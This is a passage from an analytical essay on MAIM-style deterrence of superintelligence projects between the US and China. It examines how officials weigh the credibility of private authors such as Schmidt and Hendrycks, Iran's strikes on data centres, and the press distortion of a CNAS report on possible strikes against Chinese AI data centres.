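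If leaders in both capitals believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, one of MAIM's conditions is closer to being met. In the earlier example, a state that saw a one-in-four chance that the harm was real would accept at most a 10 per cent chance of retaliation. If it saw a three-in-four chance, it would accept up to 30 per cent. The *Qiushi* essay is some evidence that Chinese elites are becoming more convinced that the harm is real.

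But worry can just as easily lead to other policies. A frightened government may regulate its own laboratories, negotiate, or race harder so that the dangerous system is at least its own. Beijing took the negotiating route in July 2025, when it proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. Washington also can't learn from a warning about an intelligence explosion what Beijing would do if an American company started one.

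### Spying and the means of sabotage

Cyber operations are harder than speeches to distinguish from MAIM, because spying and sabotage require much the same access. An intruder who can copy a laboratory's model can often corrupt it too.

The American government has been improving its access to foreign networks. Citing current and former officials, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the government was testing how well Mythos, a powerful AI model from Anthropic, could break into highly protected foreign networks. The Pentagon had earlier banned Anthropic's products, but the National Security Agency could still use them. A recently departed senior official said that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

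If such tests succeed, the United States will have more of the capabilities that the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder require. A capability counts toward the fifth level of uptake, plans and capabilities, only if the government acquired or assigned it for the purpose in the proposal. The tests of Mythos, as officials described them, do not meet this standard. Intelligence agencies were breaking into foreign networks long before anyone proposed MAIM, and they would want a better tool for it in any case. An order to prepare an attack on a Chinese laboratory in case it began an intelligence recursion would qualify.

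The distinction matters to the target as well. A Chinese laboratory that finds American intruders in its network will probably assume they came to steal, as intruders usually do. It will tighten its security, but it has no reason to think it could have avoided the intrusion by automating less of its research.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres

Iran's government attacked data centres in 2026, though for reasons that had little to do with superintelligence. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February, Iran fired missiles and drones at American bases and civilian infrastructure across the Middle East. In March some hit three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which disrupted banks and payment services. About a month later another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Iran then declared eighteen major technology companies, including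 Microsoft, Google and Meta, legitimate military targets. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College describe these events in an article for the Modern War Institute.

Vogt and Kollars think the strikes punished important American companies and the local organisations that relied on them, and warned of more strikes if Iran's demands went unmet. Iran had therefore carried out an attack and threatened further ones in the name of a state, which no private author can do.

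Even so, the strikes were not MAIM. Iran was retaliating for an attack on its armed forces and leaders, and nothing in Vogt and Kollars's account links its choice of targets to anyone's progress in AI. Amazon could not have avoided the strikes by halting a training run. The data centres were also in third countries, where hitting them was less provocative than hitting data centres in Virginia or Texas would have been. Vogt and Kollars note that most American and Chinese data centres will be on home soil, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks.

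The strikes are still stronger evidence than a text that a state can and will hit a data centre. Before March 2026 a sceptic could treat such attacks as a think-tank scenario. They are much weaker evidence of whether China or the United States would attack the other's AI projects in peacetime. Suppose Washington puts the chance that China is willing to attack an advanced American project at 50 per cent, and the chance that a willing China would succeed at 60 per cent, for an overall risk of 30 per cent. If the Iranian strikes persuade Washington that data centres are more fragile than it thought, and it raises the chance of success to 90 per cent, the risk rises to 45 per cent, still below the two-in-three chance needed to deter a state in the earlier example. Iran's conduct is poor evidence of China's intentions, so Washington has little reason to raise its estimate of China's willingness,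 and without that change even certain success would raise the risk only to 50 per cent.

Iran also had less to lose by escalating. The state in the earlier example was at peace and stood to lose 20 from retaliation, so it would act only if retaliation was fairly unlikely. A state already being bombed might lose only 5 more from retaliation. If a strike still gains it 8, it will strike even if retaliation is certain. A government deciding whether to start a conflict over a rival's training run would be in the first state's position.

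The precedent might even hurt MAIM, under which states are meant to treat sabotage as something short of war. Iran put data centres on a list of wartime targets, next to military bases. If other governments come to see data centres the same way, a missile strike on one will look like the start of a war, and the state attacked will be more likely to respond as if it were.

The strikes also did not end construction in the region. Vogt and Kollars report that security concerns have not fully deterred investors, and that Saudi Arabia and Oman are committing to very large new data centres. The comparison is imperfect, because investors are not governments and Iran may not have wanted to stop construction. But if missiles did not stop companies from building data centres within reach of Iran, a published warning of future sabotage seems unlikely to stop a superpower.

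### How to read official silence

Governments may say nothing about sabotaging AI projects because they are not interested in it. The American documents offer some support for this reading. The administration talks mostly about speed and leadership, and Congress gave the steering committee no money. Officials have had many chances to mention this kind of deterrence, including a hearing that a Scale AI executive attended.

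Governments may also have secret plans. Before the March 2025 hearing, the same senators had met behind closed doors with Cyber Command, the Pentagon's advanced research agency and its AI office. The committee's report may have a classified annex. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November 2026 experts urged the Pentagon to be as open about the renamed AI office as it used to be. All of this would be expected even if there were no such plans, since closed briefings and classified annexes are routine in defence policy.

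A government's public silence is weak evidence about whether it has plans to sabotage AI projects. Suppose an observer starts with a 30 per cent estimate that a government has such plans, and assumes that a government with plans would keep quiet nine times out of ten. Since a government without plans has nothing to announce, silence lowers the estimate only to about 28 per cent. Better evidence may take years to appear. Stuxnet had been operating in Iran for at least a year before a security company identified it in 2010, and Washington has never officially admitted responsibility.

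Governments' public silence is better evidence about deterrence than about whether secret plans exist. A secret plan can wreck a rival's project, but it can't persuade the rival not to start, because the rival doesn't know about it. If a Chinese leader shares this observer's estimate, the chance of sabotage will seem too low to stop a race, even if American officers already have secret orders. Secrecy could then produce the worst combination for both sides, in which a state attacks a project it never warned anyone against.

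A government could also warn its rival privately while saying nothing in public. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had done something like this at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024. Their remarks were indirect, but the Americans present took them as an admission that Chinese hacking of American infrastructure was linked to American support for Taiwan. A similar warning about AI could deter without appearing in any strategy document. It would also depend little on a published focal point, unless the two sides used one to explain which projects they meant.

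The steering committee's report could narrow the possibilities, because the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The passage on adversaries' pursuit of AGI would be the most telling. If it only forecasts what they might build and recommends defences, the Pentagon will have answered Banks's questions without changing MAIM's official status. If it names a stage of development that the United States would not tolerate, it will have introduced a red line into the official process for the first time, although a threat would still have to come from the president.

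## Does an author's standing, such as Eric Schmidt's, make a threat more believable?

Eric Schmidt can reach people whom most strategists never meet. He ran Google for a decade, chaired two bodies that advised the American government on technology, and wrote two books with Henry Kissinger. Officials are more likely to read a deterrence proposal if his name is on it. But his name doesn't necessarily make a rival government more likely to believe the threat, because different parts of an author's standing have different effects.

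Expertise means knowing how the technology behaves, for example how easily an attacker could ruin a training run. Access means being able to talk to officials and hear what they think. Interests are what the author stands to gain if readers accept the argument, whether money, office or progress for a cause. Authority is the right to speak for a state, so that the state suffers some consequence if it doesn't follow through. A retired general may have decades of expertise and easy access to ministers but no authority, while a junior diplomat reading out instructions has authority but perhaps little expertise or access.

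### Three careers

Schmidt was Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011. From 2016 to 2020 he chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology. He also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018 and which closed in 2021. He then founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private organisation that With Honor, a group supporting military veterans in Congress, describes as the commission's successor. He wrote *The Age of AI* (2021) and *Genesis* (2024) with Kissinger and, in each case, a third author. Kissinger's own case shows that a former official can keep access to foreign leaders long after losing formal authority. Xi Jinping received him in Beijing in July 2023, 46 years after he left office, and the State Department said he had gone as a private citizen.

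Alexandr Wang co-founded Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI systems. Toh and Ayoub (2026) found in *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report, that the US Army had spent more than $100 million on the company's data labelling since 2021. In March 2025, the same week Wang and his co-authors published the MAIM proposal, the Pentagon announced that Scale AI would build AI tools for planning military operations. Three months later, Meta bought 49 per cent of the company and hired Wang to lead its main AI laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

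Dan Hendrycks is the scientist of the three. He led the creation of MMLU, for years a standard test of language models' knowledge. In 2023 his Center for AI Safety organised a statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He has advised Scale AI and Elon Musk's xAI for a salary of one dollar from each.

The three had a great deal of expertise and access between them, but none could speak for the American government. When the proposal came out, the political arm of Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, published its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*. In it, the fund's director, Varun Krovi, called the paper "a call to action" and said that policymakers must put it into practice, an appeal that would have been unnecessary if the three had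 the authority to carry out the strategy themselves.

### Money and motives

Toh and Ayoub object that technology executives increasingly shape policy on products they stand to profit from, citing Schmidt's chairmanship of the NSCAI as one example. They also argue that the industry, by describing AI as the difference between winning and losing wars, has encouraged the Pentagon to take shortcuts in buying and testing it.

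CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission. CNBC found no sign that he had broken any rule, and his spokesperson said he had complied with all of them. Even when an adviser follows the rules, a reader may want to know what he owns. Schmidt has since led a company that makes AI-guided drones for Ukraine.

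Hendrycks faced a similar complaint in 2024, when the Action Fund was sponsoring a California bill on AI safety. Opponents pointed out that he held a stake in Gray Swan, a startup that sells safety testing. He gave up the stake and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to give up theirs. This was a costly signal in Fearon's sense, though it only showed that Hendrycks meant what he said.

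These interests matter more for some parts of the MAIM paper than for others. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments adopt AI-enabled weapons and make more of their advanced chips at home. Both measures would bring business to companies like those Schmidt and Wang have led or funded, so their support is unsurprising. Financial interest less easily explains the threat of sabotage, which would make large data centres, including Meta's, possible targets.

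### Schmidt's record with Congress

The NSCAI shows what well-connected authors can achieve at home when they also have an official mandate. DWT's *Defense Authorization Act Creates New “Commission on AI”* (2018) describes the commission's task as a sweeping review of AI in national security, with recommendations for Congress and the administration. Its fifteen members included executives from Amazon, Google and Oracle. Agencies lent it staff and gave it classified briefings, according to its *Final Report*. A federal judge also ruled that the commission had to answer freedom-of-information requests, according to *Transparency for Military AI*, an obligation that three private authors would not have.

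The commissioners also made their advice easy to adopt. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) came with draft legislation. After their final report, they planned to spend six months working with the White House, Congress and the Pentagon to implement its recommendations, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*.

Sources disagree on how many recommendations became law. The commission's former spokesperson counted 19 in the defence act for 2021, according to The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021). Toh and Ayoub, citing a House task force, put the total for 2021 at more than 100. The Batch also repeats a report in *Wired* that the recommendations were in "over 190 laws" that year. Congress passed fewer than 100 laws in 2021, so this figure probably refers to individual provisions. Toh and Ayoub's figure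 must include interim or subsidiary recommendations, because With Honor counts 45 in the final report. The safest conclusion is that dozens became law, and that nobody can calculate a reliable success rate without an agreed total.

For comparison, FDD's *Recipe for Success* (2025) cites Jordan Tama's study of 51 national security commissions. Those the executive branch set up in response to a crisis were the most successful, with about half of their recommendations adopted. Commissions without a crisis behind them averaged about 31 per cent. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission also had no particular crisis behind it, but the government at least partly carried out 58 per cent of its 82 proposals within two years. Its staff credited draft legislation and members who chaired the relevant congressional subcommittees. FDD houses the commission's successor and so has some reason to present it as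 a success, but the staff's explanation is plausible and suggests that fame was not the main factor.

Congress had the power to grant most of what the NSCAI obtained, such as research money, training for personnel staff and tests of recruits' aptitude for computing. Unlike deterrent threats, these measures don't depend on what foreign governments believe.

One of its proposals did depend on other states. In 2021 the commission urged Washington to affirm that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. The Biden administration adopted a similar position in its 2022 nuclear review, and Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision in November 2024. The commission may have helped, but the restraint it proposed demanded little of either side and still needed the backing of two presidents.

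Schmidt published MAIM without a mandate, and 21 months later no government had made it declared policy. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the mandate, because asking a government to threaten a nuclear power is also a much larger request than asking it to fund a training programme.

### Whom officials heed

Surveys of American officials give some evidence about how outside ideas reach them. Avey and Desch (2014), in *Policymakers follow pertinent academic research*, report that national security officials follow scholarship but find much of it irrelevant, partly because of its jargon. Of the 915 current and former senior officials they approached, 234 replied, according to LSE (2014). The gap between what scholars produce and what officials want was widest at the top of government and tended to be wider among officials with more education. Esarey (2014), in *Which Methodologies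 Are Useful for Policy-Making?*, uses the same data to show that officials rated case studies more useful than formal models or statistics.

These findings suggest that MAIM was presented well. It used the familiar Cold War comparison and was published in a version for general readers alongside the expert one. In Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), a podcast interview, Hendrycks said he had published before most officials were interested because AI might suddenly become much more prominent, and when people then asked what to do, there would be "at least something lying around". Tama's figures support that plan, since governments are readier to adopt advice after a crisis.

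The newest of these surveys suggests that contacts matter as well as written sources. Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues (2023), in *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report*, asked officials in security, trade and development to name up to three main sources of information about international affairs.

| Main source of information | Share of officials naming it |
|---|---|
| Internet news | 48% |
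| Printed newspapers | 43% |
| Colleagues and professional contacts | 36% |
| Magazines | 31% |
| Academic articles and books | 20% |

Schmidt has an advantage in nearly all of these channels. His background is also familiar to officials, 62 per cent of whom had worked in the private sector and 29 per cent at a think tank or foundation. When asked how think-tank researchers should contribute to policy, 88 per cent chose publications and only about a third chose lobbying the executive branch or Congress. Officials therefore welcome outside writing, at least in principle, but are warier of authors who lobby for it.

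Both surveys have serious limits. Only 8 per cent of the officials approached in 2022 replied, and those who did may be unusually friendly to researchers. Good Authority points out that respondents to the earlier survey came overwhelmingly from the Defense Department and were fairly senior, although junior staff are often the ones who find outside research. Neither survey measured whether officials changed a decision because of who was advising them.

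### Why a peacemaker's warning is easy to dismiss

People who want peace above all have particular difficulty being believed, even when they are heard. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, analysed this problem with a model of mediation.

A country holds 60 per cent of something, such as territory, that its rival also wants. The rival would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war but would suffer damage in fighting it, and the holder doesn't know how much. A rival that expected little damage would go to war to change the present division, while one that expected heavy damage would put up with it. A mediator has a hint about which kind of rival this is and sends the holder a message. The holder then offers a new division, and the rival either accepts it or fights.

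In the example Kydd uses for his diagrams, the rival is equally likely to be reluctant or ready to fight, and the mediator gets a hint about which, which is right 60 per cent of the time. If the hint is that the rival is reluctant, and she passes it on and the holder believes her, the holder offers the rival half the territory. Given what she knows, the chance of war is then 20 per cent. If she instead claims that the rival is ready to fight, the holder offers 58 per cent, and the chance of war drops to about 3 per cent.

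A mediator who cares only about avoiding war will therefore say that the rival is ready to fight, whatever her hint suggests. The holder can work this out, so it learns nothing from her warning and offers 55 per cent, as it would have without her warning. Even her true warnings have no effect, because the holder cannot tell them from the false ones.

The holder will believe a mediator who also wants it to keep as much as possible, because she would not recommend a needless concession. In the same example, if war would harm her as much as it would harm the holder, she must value the holder's share at least 78 per cent as highly as the holder does. If she values it more than 138 per cent as highly, the holder will again not believe her, because she would play down a real danger to protect its share.

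Kydd's cases show that high office does not guarantee that a warning will be believed. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, sent an envoy to tell the Argentine leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." Haig was right, but he could speak only for the United States, and because he sympathized with Britain, he would have had reason to say the same thing if he had thought Britain was bluffing.

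In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin had more success in Belgrade. Russians warned the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, to take the prospect of a NATO ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Kydd argues that Milošević could trust a warning from Russia because Russia was on his side. Kydd also notes that other scholars doubt that Russia was still on his side, or that fear of invasion was decisive.

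The wider evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Kydd cites one study in which neutral interventions were associated with longer conflicts than biased ones, and another in which states that challenged others in a crisis did worse when the mediator was their own ally. But many of those mediators were great powers, which could also have used rewards and punishments. *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, by Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, argues that unbiased mediators can be credible if they are democratic governments, which have a reason to be honest because their press may expose a lie and their voters may punish them for it.

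AI safety advocates usually want to avoid the race itself, but their incentive is much the same. An advocate who wants both governments to stop will be tempted to tell each that the other is ready to sabotage its projects. If the advocate would always give this warning when the rival was willing to sabotage, and nine times in ten when it was not, the warning is only 1.1 times as likely when the rival is willing. This is the same ratio assumed earlier for a private strategist's book, and it barely changes a reader's estimate of the rival's willingness.

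Advocates can make themselves more believable by reporting facts that weaken their case. Hendrycks did so in the podcast when he said that China was not yet talking about MAIM and had probably not been considering it. An advocate who wanted only to frighten Washington would have left that out, so the admission is more believable than a claim that Beijing was already planning sabotage would have been.

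### Advice against the speaker's interest

In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), the political scientist Randall Calvert found that biased advisers can be useful. Calvert's advisers lean towards one recommendation, and the person they advise knows which. When such an adviser recommends the opposite, the advice is unusually informative. Kydd notes, in comparing the two models, that Calvert's advisers do not scheme.

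Imagine an official who is 85 per cent sure that her country should start a crash programme to build superintelligence, and who will go ahead if she is still more than 50 per cent sure after taking advice. She can consult one of three people:

| Adviser | Says "don't" when the programme is a mistake | Says "don't" when it is a good idea | Her confidence after hearing "don't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advocate | 100% | 90% | 84% |
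| Neutral expert | 80% | 20% | 59% |
| Technology enthusiast | 40% | 5% | 41% |

She cancels the programme if the enthusiast advises against it, but not if the neutral expert does, even though the enthusiast is a worse judge and usually fails to spot a mistake.

Alex Cukierman and Mariano Tommasi applied similar reasoning to politicians in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (1998). Voters don't have all the information a leader has. If a leader known for hostility to communism proposes friendlier relations with China, as Richard Nixon did, voters infer that circumstances justify the policy, because the leader's ideology would not favor it. Survey experiments by Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks, published as *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), support this. American respondents had more confidence in a conciliatory policy when a hawk pursued it than when a dove did.

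On this reasoning, Schmidt and Wang make MAIM more believable than Hendrycks could alone. Critics had accused Schmidt's commission of promoting an arms race in military AI. In January 2025, Wang told President Trump in a newspaper advertisement that America must win the AI war. Two months later, both men signed a warning against a bid for AI dominance. An American official who expects such warnings from safety advocates might well take this one more seriously because it came from Schmidt and Wang.

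There are reasons to discount this effect, however. "Superintelligence Strategy" argued against a government "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which might have pushed private companies aside, so its advice was not clearly against the two executives' interests. Wang then went on to lead a laboratory with "superintelligence" in its name, which makes him seem less worried than his signature suggested, although a company's product is not the same as a state's bid for a monopoly. The three signatures are also not fully independent, since Hendrycks was advising Wang's company when they wrote the paper.

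A statement can also go against one of an author's interests while serving another. In the podcast, Hendrycks doubted that AI companies should try to make themselves proof against spying by a superpower, because he thought it would take many years, hurt American competitiveness and make the rivalry less stable. This view is surprising from a safety advocate, which makes it more believable, but less surprising from an adviser to AI companies, which would have to pay for the security.

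Standing like Schmidt's helps at home because it gets a proposal read, and because advice to hold back is more persuasive from someone known for wanting America to win. If the president were seriously considering a declared policy of sabotage, Schmidt could plausibly affect the decision. The NSCAI's record suggests he would have a better chance with draft orders, allies in Congress and a crisis that made officials look for ideas.

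### Credibility abroad

Schmidt and Wang's reputation helps them in Washington but makes them less believable in Beijing. A warning that the United States would sabotage a Chinese project encourages China to hold back, and both men would like America to stay ahead. They would therefore have reason to give the warning even if it were false, as Haig did with Argentina. Hendrycks has the peacemaker's problem instead. Kydd's reasoning implies that a Chinese strategist who wanted China to win would be more convincing. But Kydd also points out that the people closest to one side often know least about the other, so a Chinese strategist may have little idea what an American president would order.

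Schmidt's expertise keeps more of its credibility in China than the other parts of his standing, because Chinese engineers can check his technical claims whatever they think of his motives. But his expertise doesn't show whether anyone would order an attack.

Schmidt's access might help with that if Chinese readers thought he had learned something from his contacts. Suppose they think he would have published with probability 0.9 if officials had told him privately that they were willing to carry out sabotage, and 0.6 if officials had shown no interest. Publication is then 1.5 times as likely in the first case, so a Chinese leader who started at even odds would raise the estimate of American willingness to 60 per cent. An unknown author could not raise it as much, but 60 per cent is still below the two-thirds needed to deter the state in the earlier example, even if sabotage were certain to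 succeed.

Those figures probably overstate the significance of Schmidt's authorship. His years at the Defense Innovation Board and the NSCAI ended under earlier administrations, and he had been publishing on AI and national security for years, so another paper from him can be explained without supposing a secret. Hendrycks also presented MAIM in the podcast as a description of where the world might be later, which does not fit a decision the United States had already made.

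Fame does help with the other half of the problem, getting two governments to think of the same line. Each can be fairly sure that the other has noticed a paper by Google's former chief executive, and neither has to trust him, as with the spinner.

However famous Schmidt is, the United States loses no credibility if it fails to carry out a threat he made as a private citizen. If a president sent him to Beijing as an official envoy with the same warning, the United States would lose some credibility by failing to act, even though his expertise and investments would be the same as before.

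## How do foreign readers tell an author's view from a government's?

In the spring of 2006 two American political scientists, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States might soon be able to destroy Russia's nuclear arsenal in a surprise attack. Neither held office, but Yegor Gaidar, a former Russian prime minister, wrote in the *Financial Times* that the article had an explosive effect in Russia and that even analysts who were not anti-American took it for official thinking. Later that year an assistant secretary of defense replied in *Foreign Affairs*, rejecting the article's account of American policy.

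A government that reads a private author's text about attacking it can explain the text in at least three ways. The author may be giving a personal opinion. The text may reflect what officials think, because the author talks to them or shares their assumptions. Or it may be a trial balloon, an idea that officials want someone else to publish so that they can watch the reaction and deny any part in it. The words could be identical in all three cases, so the foreign government has to judge from other evidence, such as the author's career, who funded the work and how officials react to it.

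### From a report to a headline

Chinese readers faced this problem in September 2026. On 27 August the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had published *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026) by Jacob Stokes, who studies US-China relations. *Superpowers and AGI* assumes, without predicting, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and works through what the two governments might do. Stokes doubted that AGI would automatically make either country dominant.

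His nine recommendations included discussing AGI with China through diplomatic channels, running an exercise on when and how Washington might intervene to keep China from building AGI, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China got it first.

Stokes considered bombing among other measures in the report, but did not mention it in the summary or recommendations. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quoted him as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". Stokes also wrote that bombing would cross a threshold neither country had yet crossed, and that agencies would have to consider the risk of a general war.

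At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. Reporters covering his remarks did not name the event, and CNAS's *The AI Open-Weight Debate* (2026), which took place that afternoon, had three other featured speakers. Most readers therefore knew his spoken remarks only through the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, whose story other outlets repeated.

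Some coverage changed Stokes's meaning. Wilkins joined a spoken remark to a sentence from the report as though Stokes had written both, and told readers that the report assumed AGI was inevitable. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), published by Guancha, a nationalist news site in Shanghai, reported that Stokes was threatening preventive strikes, when he had listed them among the options to consider.

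Stokes had said that officials should learn the science of AI before working out policy, as an earlier generation had done with nuclear weapons. Kankan News's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026) likewise misrepresented this comparison, treating it as an analogy for the strikes themselves. It then quoted Peng Jiahao, a researcher at the Shanghai AI research institute, who objected that AGI is not a weapon but a foundation for other technology, like the internet. That is a sensible point, but Stokes's comparison was about how officials learn.

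By 11 September, some headlines no longer included the word "consider". Collins's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (2026) attributed that instruction to a "Former Obama Admin Official". WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* ("crazy proposal", 2026) had a similar headline in German.

| Date | Source | What the United States should do |
|---|---|---|
| 27 August | Stokes's recommendation | Hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene |
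| 3 September | Stokes's spoken remarks | Assess what intelligence it would need to justify extreme measures |
| 4 September | Wilkins's headline | Consider military strikes on data centres |
| 4 September | Guancha's headline | Attack data centres |
| 11 September | Headlines by Collins and WinFuture | Bomb data centres |

Stokes had raised the subject of strikes himself, so the journalists did not invent it. But he had called for the government to study an attack, and a Chinese official who saw only the last headlines would have thought he had called for the attack itself.

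### What the label conveyed

Stokes did work in the Obama administration, on the national security staff of then Vice President Joe Biden, according to *Jacob Stokes Bio* (2024) from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China. But that administration ended in January 2017, and the president in September 2026 was Donald Trump, a Republican who had spent years attacking Obama's record. If Trump's officials had wanted to float an idea, they would probably have picked somebody closer to them. The label is therefore weak evidence against a trial balloon, although a reader in a hurry may notice only the word "official".

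WinFuture called Stokes a US expert, which conveys less about his past but is less misleading about his present position. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, made a different mistake by attributing the proposal to CNAS as an institution. An earlier CNAS report (2025) included the organization's usual disclaimer that it takes no institutional positions and that its publications reflect only their authors' views.

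Despite its headline, Guancha told its readers that a think-tank report is not a US government decision. It added that openly discussing such strikes still poisons the atmosphere. Peng took the report as a sign of a wider American tendency to treat AGI as a weapon to contain.

In *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* (Hu, 2026), Hu Xijin, the former editor of the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, warned readers not to dismiss the report as one man's fantasy. He argued that Stokes, a former official, might return to government, and noted that Kurt Campbell, a co-founder of CNAS, had gone on to coordinate Asia policy in the White House. On this view, the report matters as a forecast because it shows what future officials may already believe.

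Hu's argument has some historical support, since members of the Harvard-MIT seminar went to work for Kennedy. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly traces the idea of controlling computing power from private researchers' papers to American policy on China. But these are cases in which the ideas caught on. Most think-tank authors never get to carry out their proposals, and those who return to government have to persuade colleagues and presidents who may disagree.

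None of this coverage quotes an official of either government responding to the report. China's foreign ministry is willing to answer Americans. Wu and Wan (2026) reported in *外交部：美官员攻击中国科技企业言论颠倒黑白* that its spokesman Lin Jian condemned social media posts about Chinese technology companies as bullying on 24 August. But serving officials wrote those posts, and a reporter had asked about them at a briefing. If the ministry did not respond to Stokes's report, it may have regarded him as a private person, or perhaps nobody asked.

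### Money, timing and denial

Government funding gives a rival another reason for suspicion. CNAS publishes a list of its donors, which have included American government agencies and defence contractors. Such funding shows that officials value an institution's work, but not that they agree with a particular report. RAND, for example, criticised the Air Force, its main customer, in its study of bomber bases. It would matter more if an agency had commissioned the report in question and approved its text, but foreign readers can rarely find that out.

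The timing is also ambiguous. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a newsletter of 2 September, promoted the report ahead of Xi Jinping's planned visit to Washington. i-Media's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), from a Taiwanese outlet, pointed out that talk of strikes contradicted the two governments' preparations for formal talks on AI safety that month. A suspicious reader could see the timing as an attempt to pressure Xi, but think tanks like to publish before summits, when journalists are looking for stories. The same newsletter listed an article in which Stokes and a colleague urged Trump to talk to Xi about military AI, which fits poorly with a plan to intimidate him.

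A government can disavow a text to correct a misreading, but it would also disavow its own trial balloon if the reaction was bad, since it used an outside author to preserve deniability. Suppose a Chinese analyst initially sees an 80 per cent chance that a report is private opinion, a 15 per cent chance that it reflects official thinking and a 5 per cent chance that it is a trial balloon. The analyst expects Washington to disavow 10 per cent of private opinions, stay silent about 89 per cent and endorse 1 per cent. For texts that reflect official thinking, the analyst expects it to disavow 10 per cent, stay silent about 80 per cent and endorse 10 per cent. For trial balloons, the corresponding figures are 40, 50 and 10 per cent.

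| What Washington does | Private opinion | Official thinking | Trial balloon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Stays silent | 83% | 14% | 3% |
| Disavows the report | 70% | 13% | 17% |
| Endorses the report | 29% | 54% | 18% |

A government's silence barely changes a foreign analyst's estimates, because governments ignore most of what think tanks publish. Washington's disavowal more than triples the analyst's estimate of the probability that the report is a trial balloon, because the analyst wonders why Washington bothered to respond. This effect depends on how often the government issues denials. If it disavowed 40 per cent of all such reports, whatever their origin, a denial would not change the analyst's estimates. A government that comments routinely is therefore easier to believe than one that comments only when a text causes trouble. It could also make a more binding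 commitment than a statement, such as formally promising not to attack AI projects, as Mazarr proposed.

A government that says nothing about an article may still agree with it. In a 2017 study in *International Organization*, Roseanne McManus and Keren Yarhi-Milo argued that the United States tends to signal support for weaker autocratic partners "offstage", in less visible ways, because open support would be awkward at home. A government may likewise have domestic reasons not to endorse an idea it favours. But the offstage signals in their study still came from the government, and a rival that treats any convenient article as such a signal will often mistake an author's view for the government's.

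David Lindsey's *Diplomacy through Agents*, also from 2017, is about messages that leaders send through diplomats. An envoy's own preferences affect how far the other side believes the message. A leader can choose an envoy with this in mind, so the other side can learn something about what the leader wants from the choice itself. Nothing in the coverage suggests that anyone in the Trump administration chose Stokes, so his report lacks this evidence.

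### Asking the author

Foreign readers can question a report's author in person through track-two dialogue, which means talks between private experts from rival countries, often with their governments' knowledge. An expert can explain at the start whom he speaks for, as Paul Doty did in Moscow in 1967. This tells listeners more about whose view they are hearing than a report's title page could.

The other side can then ask whether anybody in government requested the work, or which departments would oppose it. An expert who hopes to be invited back has some reason to answer honestly. Suppose experts deny official involvement 95 per cent of the time when there is none and 40 per cent of the time when there is some. If the Chinese analyst starts with a 20 per cent estimate of involvement, a denial lowers it to just under 10 per cent. In the earlier example, a public disavowal raised the same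 estimate to 30 per cent.

Private talks have their own weaknesses. The expert may not know what officials are planning, or may have last spoken to them years ago. Officials can also use such a meeting to test reactions to an idea, and listeners may report home only what their superiors want to hear.

The clearest recent test of what such talks can achieve is the Biden-Xi statement of November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing had been holding talks on related questions of AI and national security since 2019. Schmidt's commission had made its recommendation on human control of nuclear weapons in 2021.

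The American government had adopted the principle by October 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly called on China and Russia to match it. American officials were therefore already making the case themselves before the presidents met. If experts made a difference after 2022, it was most likely in Beijing, where they could explain why the request was not a trap.

Colin Kahl was the Pentagon's head of policy when the 2022 nuclear review came out and later joined Brookings as a scholar. Chinese colleagues could therefore learn from him how the American position had developed, while knowing that he no longer spoke for Washington. In January 2025, two months after the statement, he helped open Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a public discussion with the Chinese scholars Dong Ting and Lu Chuanying. Kahl has also written a CNAS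 report with Stokes, which might lead Chinese analysts to place Stokes closer to official circles than his own career suggests.

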